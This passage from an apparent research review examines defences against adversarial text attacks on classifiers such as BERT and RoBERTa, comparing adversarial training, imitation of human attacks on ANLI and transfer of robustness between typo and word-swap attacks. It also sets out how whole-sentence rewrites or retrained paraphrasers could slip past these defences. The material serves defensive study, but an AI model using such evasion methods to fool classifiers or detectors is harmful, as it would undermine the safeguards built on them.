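The typo corrector and the robust encodings were tested only against character edits, and RTD-Guard only against word-level attacks. Zhu and colleagues left out character attacks because spelling checkers often catch them, though Charmer's results make that doubtful. They also left out sentence-level attacks because of low success rates and poor similarity to the original text. But the two studies they cite for this, one by Song and colleagues, are about universal triggers, which don't rewrite the sentence.

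A whole-sentence rewrite could get past all three defences. A spelling corrector has no misspellings to correct, and a guarantee based on lists of allowed changes to each word doesn't cover a new word order. RTD-Guard might still catch a rewrite whose effect depends on a few odd words, but a paraphrase model generates words that fit together, so there may be few odd ones to detect. Masking five tokens also may not undo a change spread across the whole sentence.

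### Retraining on adversarial texts

Adversarial training can in principle deal with any kind of change. In the simplest form, the defender adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels and retrains the classifier. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) also describes a white-box form, in which the defender changes the training loss instead of adding texts. The classifier then learns to resist small input shifts that are calculated to increase its loss.

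The speed of the attack limits how many adversarial texts the defender can add to the training data. At TextFooler's 166 queries per short film review, attacking all 6,920 training reviews in SST-2 once would take about 1.15 million queries. The defender owns the classifier, so these queries use only computing time, but the resulting texts may no longer fool the classifier after retraining. A model trained to write adversarial texts can produce a new version of every review without a search.

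Adding more texts doesn't necessarily help, though. Across their datasets, Kassem and Saad found no clear link between the improvement and the number of texts they added from their trained paraphraser, TPRL. For SST-2, they added an average of only 359 texts to the training data. The table shows accuracy on adversarial texts from TPRL and from the style-transfer attack, before and after retraining on each attack's own texts.

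| Classifier | TPRL: before | After | Style transfer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 42.3% | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| BERT-large | 41.5% | 44.4% | 30.0% | 51.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 37.3% | 43.4% | 29.3% | 57.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.3% | 49.2% | 28.0% | 52.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 34.7% | 47.8% | 36.8% | 45.3% |

All five classifiers still got more than half of TPRL's texts wrong after retraining. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct, since annotators rejected 28% of TPRL's texts as invalid. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed little. It rose in 19 of 23 comparisons and fell in four, with changes between −1.4 and +2.8 percentage points.

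Style transfer seems to have helped more, but annotators had accepted only about a third of its texts. If a text's sentiment has changed, training a classifier to give it the original label teaches the classifier a mistake. On ordinary SST-2 reviews, training on style-transferred texts lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 1.3 to 3.0 points. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, fell to 49.9%, probably because it gave every review the same label. Training on SCPN's paraphrases produced the same figure.

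### Imitating human attackers

People who try to fool a classifier do more than swap synonyms. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) trained a text generator on human attacks and used its output to train the classifier. The study used ANLI, an inference dataset from three rounds in which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model. After each round, the dataset's creators trained a stronger model for the next.

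Sinha and colleagues trained only on the first round's 16,900 examples and kept the later rounds for testing. They built two generators from T5, direct imitation and ICE. Direct imitation takes a premise and a label and writes a matching hypothesis. ICE adds a small classifier that steers each new word towards the intended label. ICE often recombines phrases from human attacks. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about the population of Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort.

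The table shows the accuracy of BERT-large on human attacks. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

| Training data added to the human attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

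The word-swapping attacks made the classifier worse on the first two rounds and only slightly better on the third. ICE raised accuracy on the second and third rounds by about 11 percentage points. When ICE imitated ordinary inference data instead of human attacks, accuracy stayed at about 34% on all three rounds, so the generated texts seem to be useful because they imitate human attacks.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why TextFooler's examples did badly as training data. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 texts from each method and found that the label was correct for 51% of TextFooler's, 39% of direct imitation's and 78% of ICE's. Training on direct imitation's texts still helped, even though they had the most wrong labels. TextFooler also fooled the classifiers more often than either generator did, so a high attack success rate is a poor guide to which examples will be useful for training.

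The generator doesn't need all 16,900 human examples. With 1,024, direct imitation raised accuracy to 36.5% on round two and 36.1% on round three, though accuracy on round one fell slightly. With 200 or fewer, accuracy fell on round two and barely changed on round three. The classifier itself seems to have been trained on the full first round in every case, so the test doesn't show that 1,000 human attacks in total would be enough for a defender.

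The results for hate speech are weaker. They are measured by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Direct imitation raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round used for training but didn't help on later rounds. ICE raised the AUC on later rounds from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but these gains are about as large as the standard errors.

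### Does robustness carry over between levels?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews using one kind of attack, then tested it against others. Their character-level attack was Charmer, limited to one edit, and their token-level attack was TextGrad. The training penalised the classifier for treating an altered review differently from the original.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Success of one-character attack | Success of TextFooler |
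|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits gave no protection against word swaps. Training on token changes gave some protection against TextFooler but none against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training on token changes makes typos more damaging, but the 3.3-point difference is smaller than the reported 4.9-point spread across five training runs.

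A likely reason defences don't carry over between typos and synonyms is that typos produce unfamiliar tokens, while synonyms are familiar tokens that the classifier weighs wrongly.

The losses in accuracy are less certain. The ordinary classifier seems to be a publicly available model, while the other two were trained for a single pass through the data, so some of the gap may come from shorter training.

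A multi-level attack could use whichever kind of change the classifier wasn't trained on. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on both character and word changes, or a sentence-level attack. On ANLI, training on word swaps did little or nothing for accuracy on hypotheses written by people, which suggests that it doesn't protect against larger changes either.

### Training against an attacker that doesn't change

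A model trained to generate attacks tends to repeat whatever worked during training, as Roth and colleagues' paraphraser did when it ended reviews with "but there is something". If a defender adds many reviews with that ending to the classifier's training data, the classifier can learn to ignore the phrase. The classifier will then handle new texts from the same model well, but an attacker can retrain the model to find another phrase.

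Kassem and Saad appear to have used the same adversarial test texts before and after retraining, so their improvement of 3 to 13 percentage points measures resistance to a text generator trained against the old classifier. A harder test would be to train TPRL again, this time against the retrained classifier, and measure how often it succeeds.

The ANLI rounds show that such gains can shrink quickly on later attacks, even when the attackers are human. Training BERT-large on the first round cut its error rate from 78% to 56% on that round's attacks and from 73% to 67% on the second round's. Its error rate stayed at 71% on the third round's attacks, which people had written against a different and stronger model.

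A defender can retrain the attacker after each update to the classifier, so the attacker has to find new weaknesses. This takes more computing time, and the attacker may still return to the same few kinds of change. Testing with attacks not used in training would reveal this. Sinha and colleagues warn that their classifiers may have become too specialised in human attacks and might do worse against other methods, such as TextFooler. Their training also lowered accuracy on ordinary inference data. They didn't collect new human attacks on the improved classifiers, so their results don't show how long the improvement would last once people adapted.
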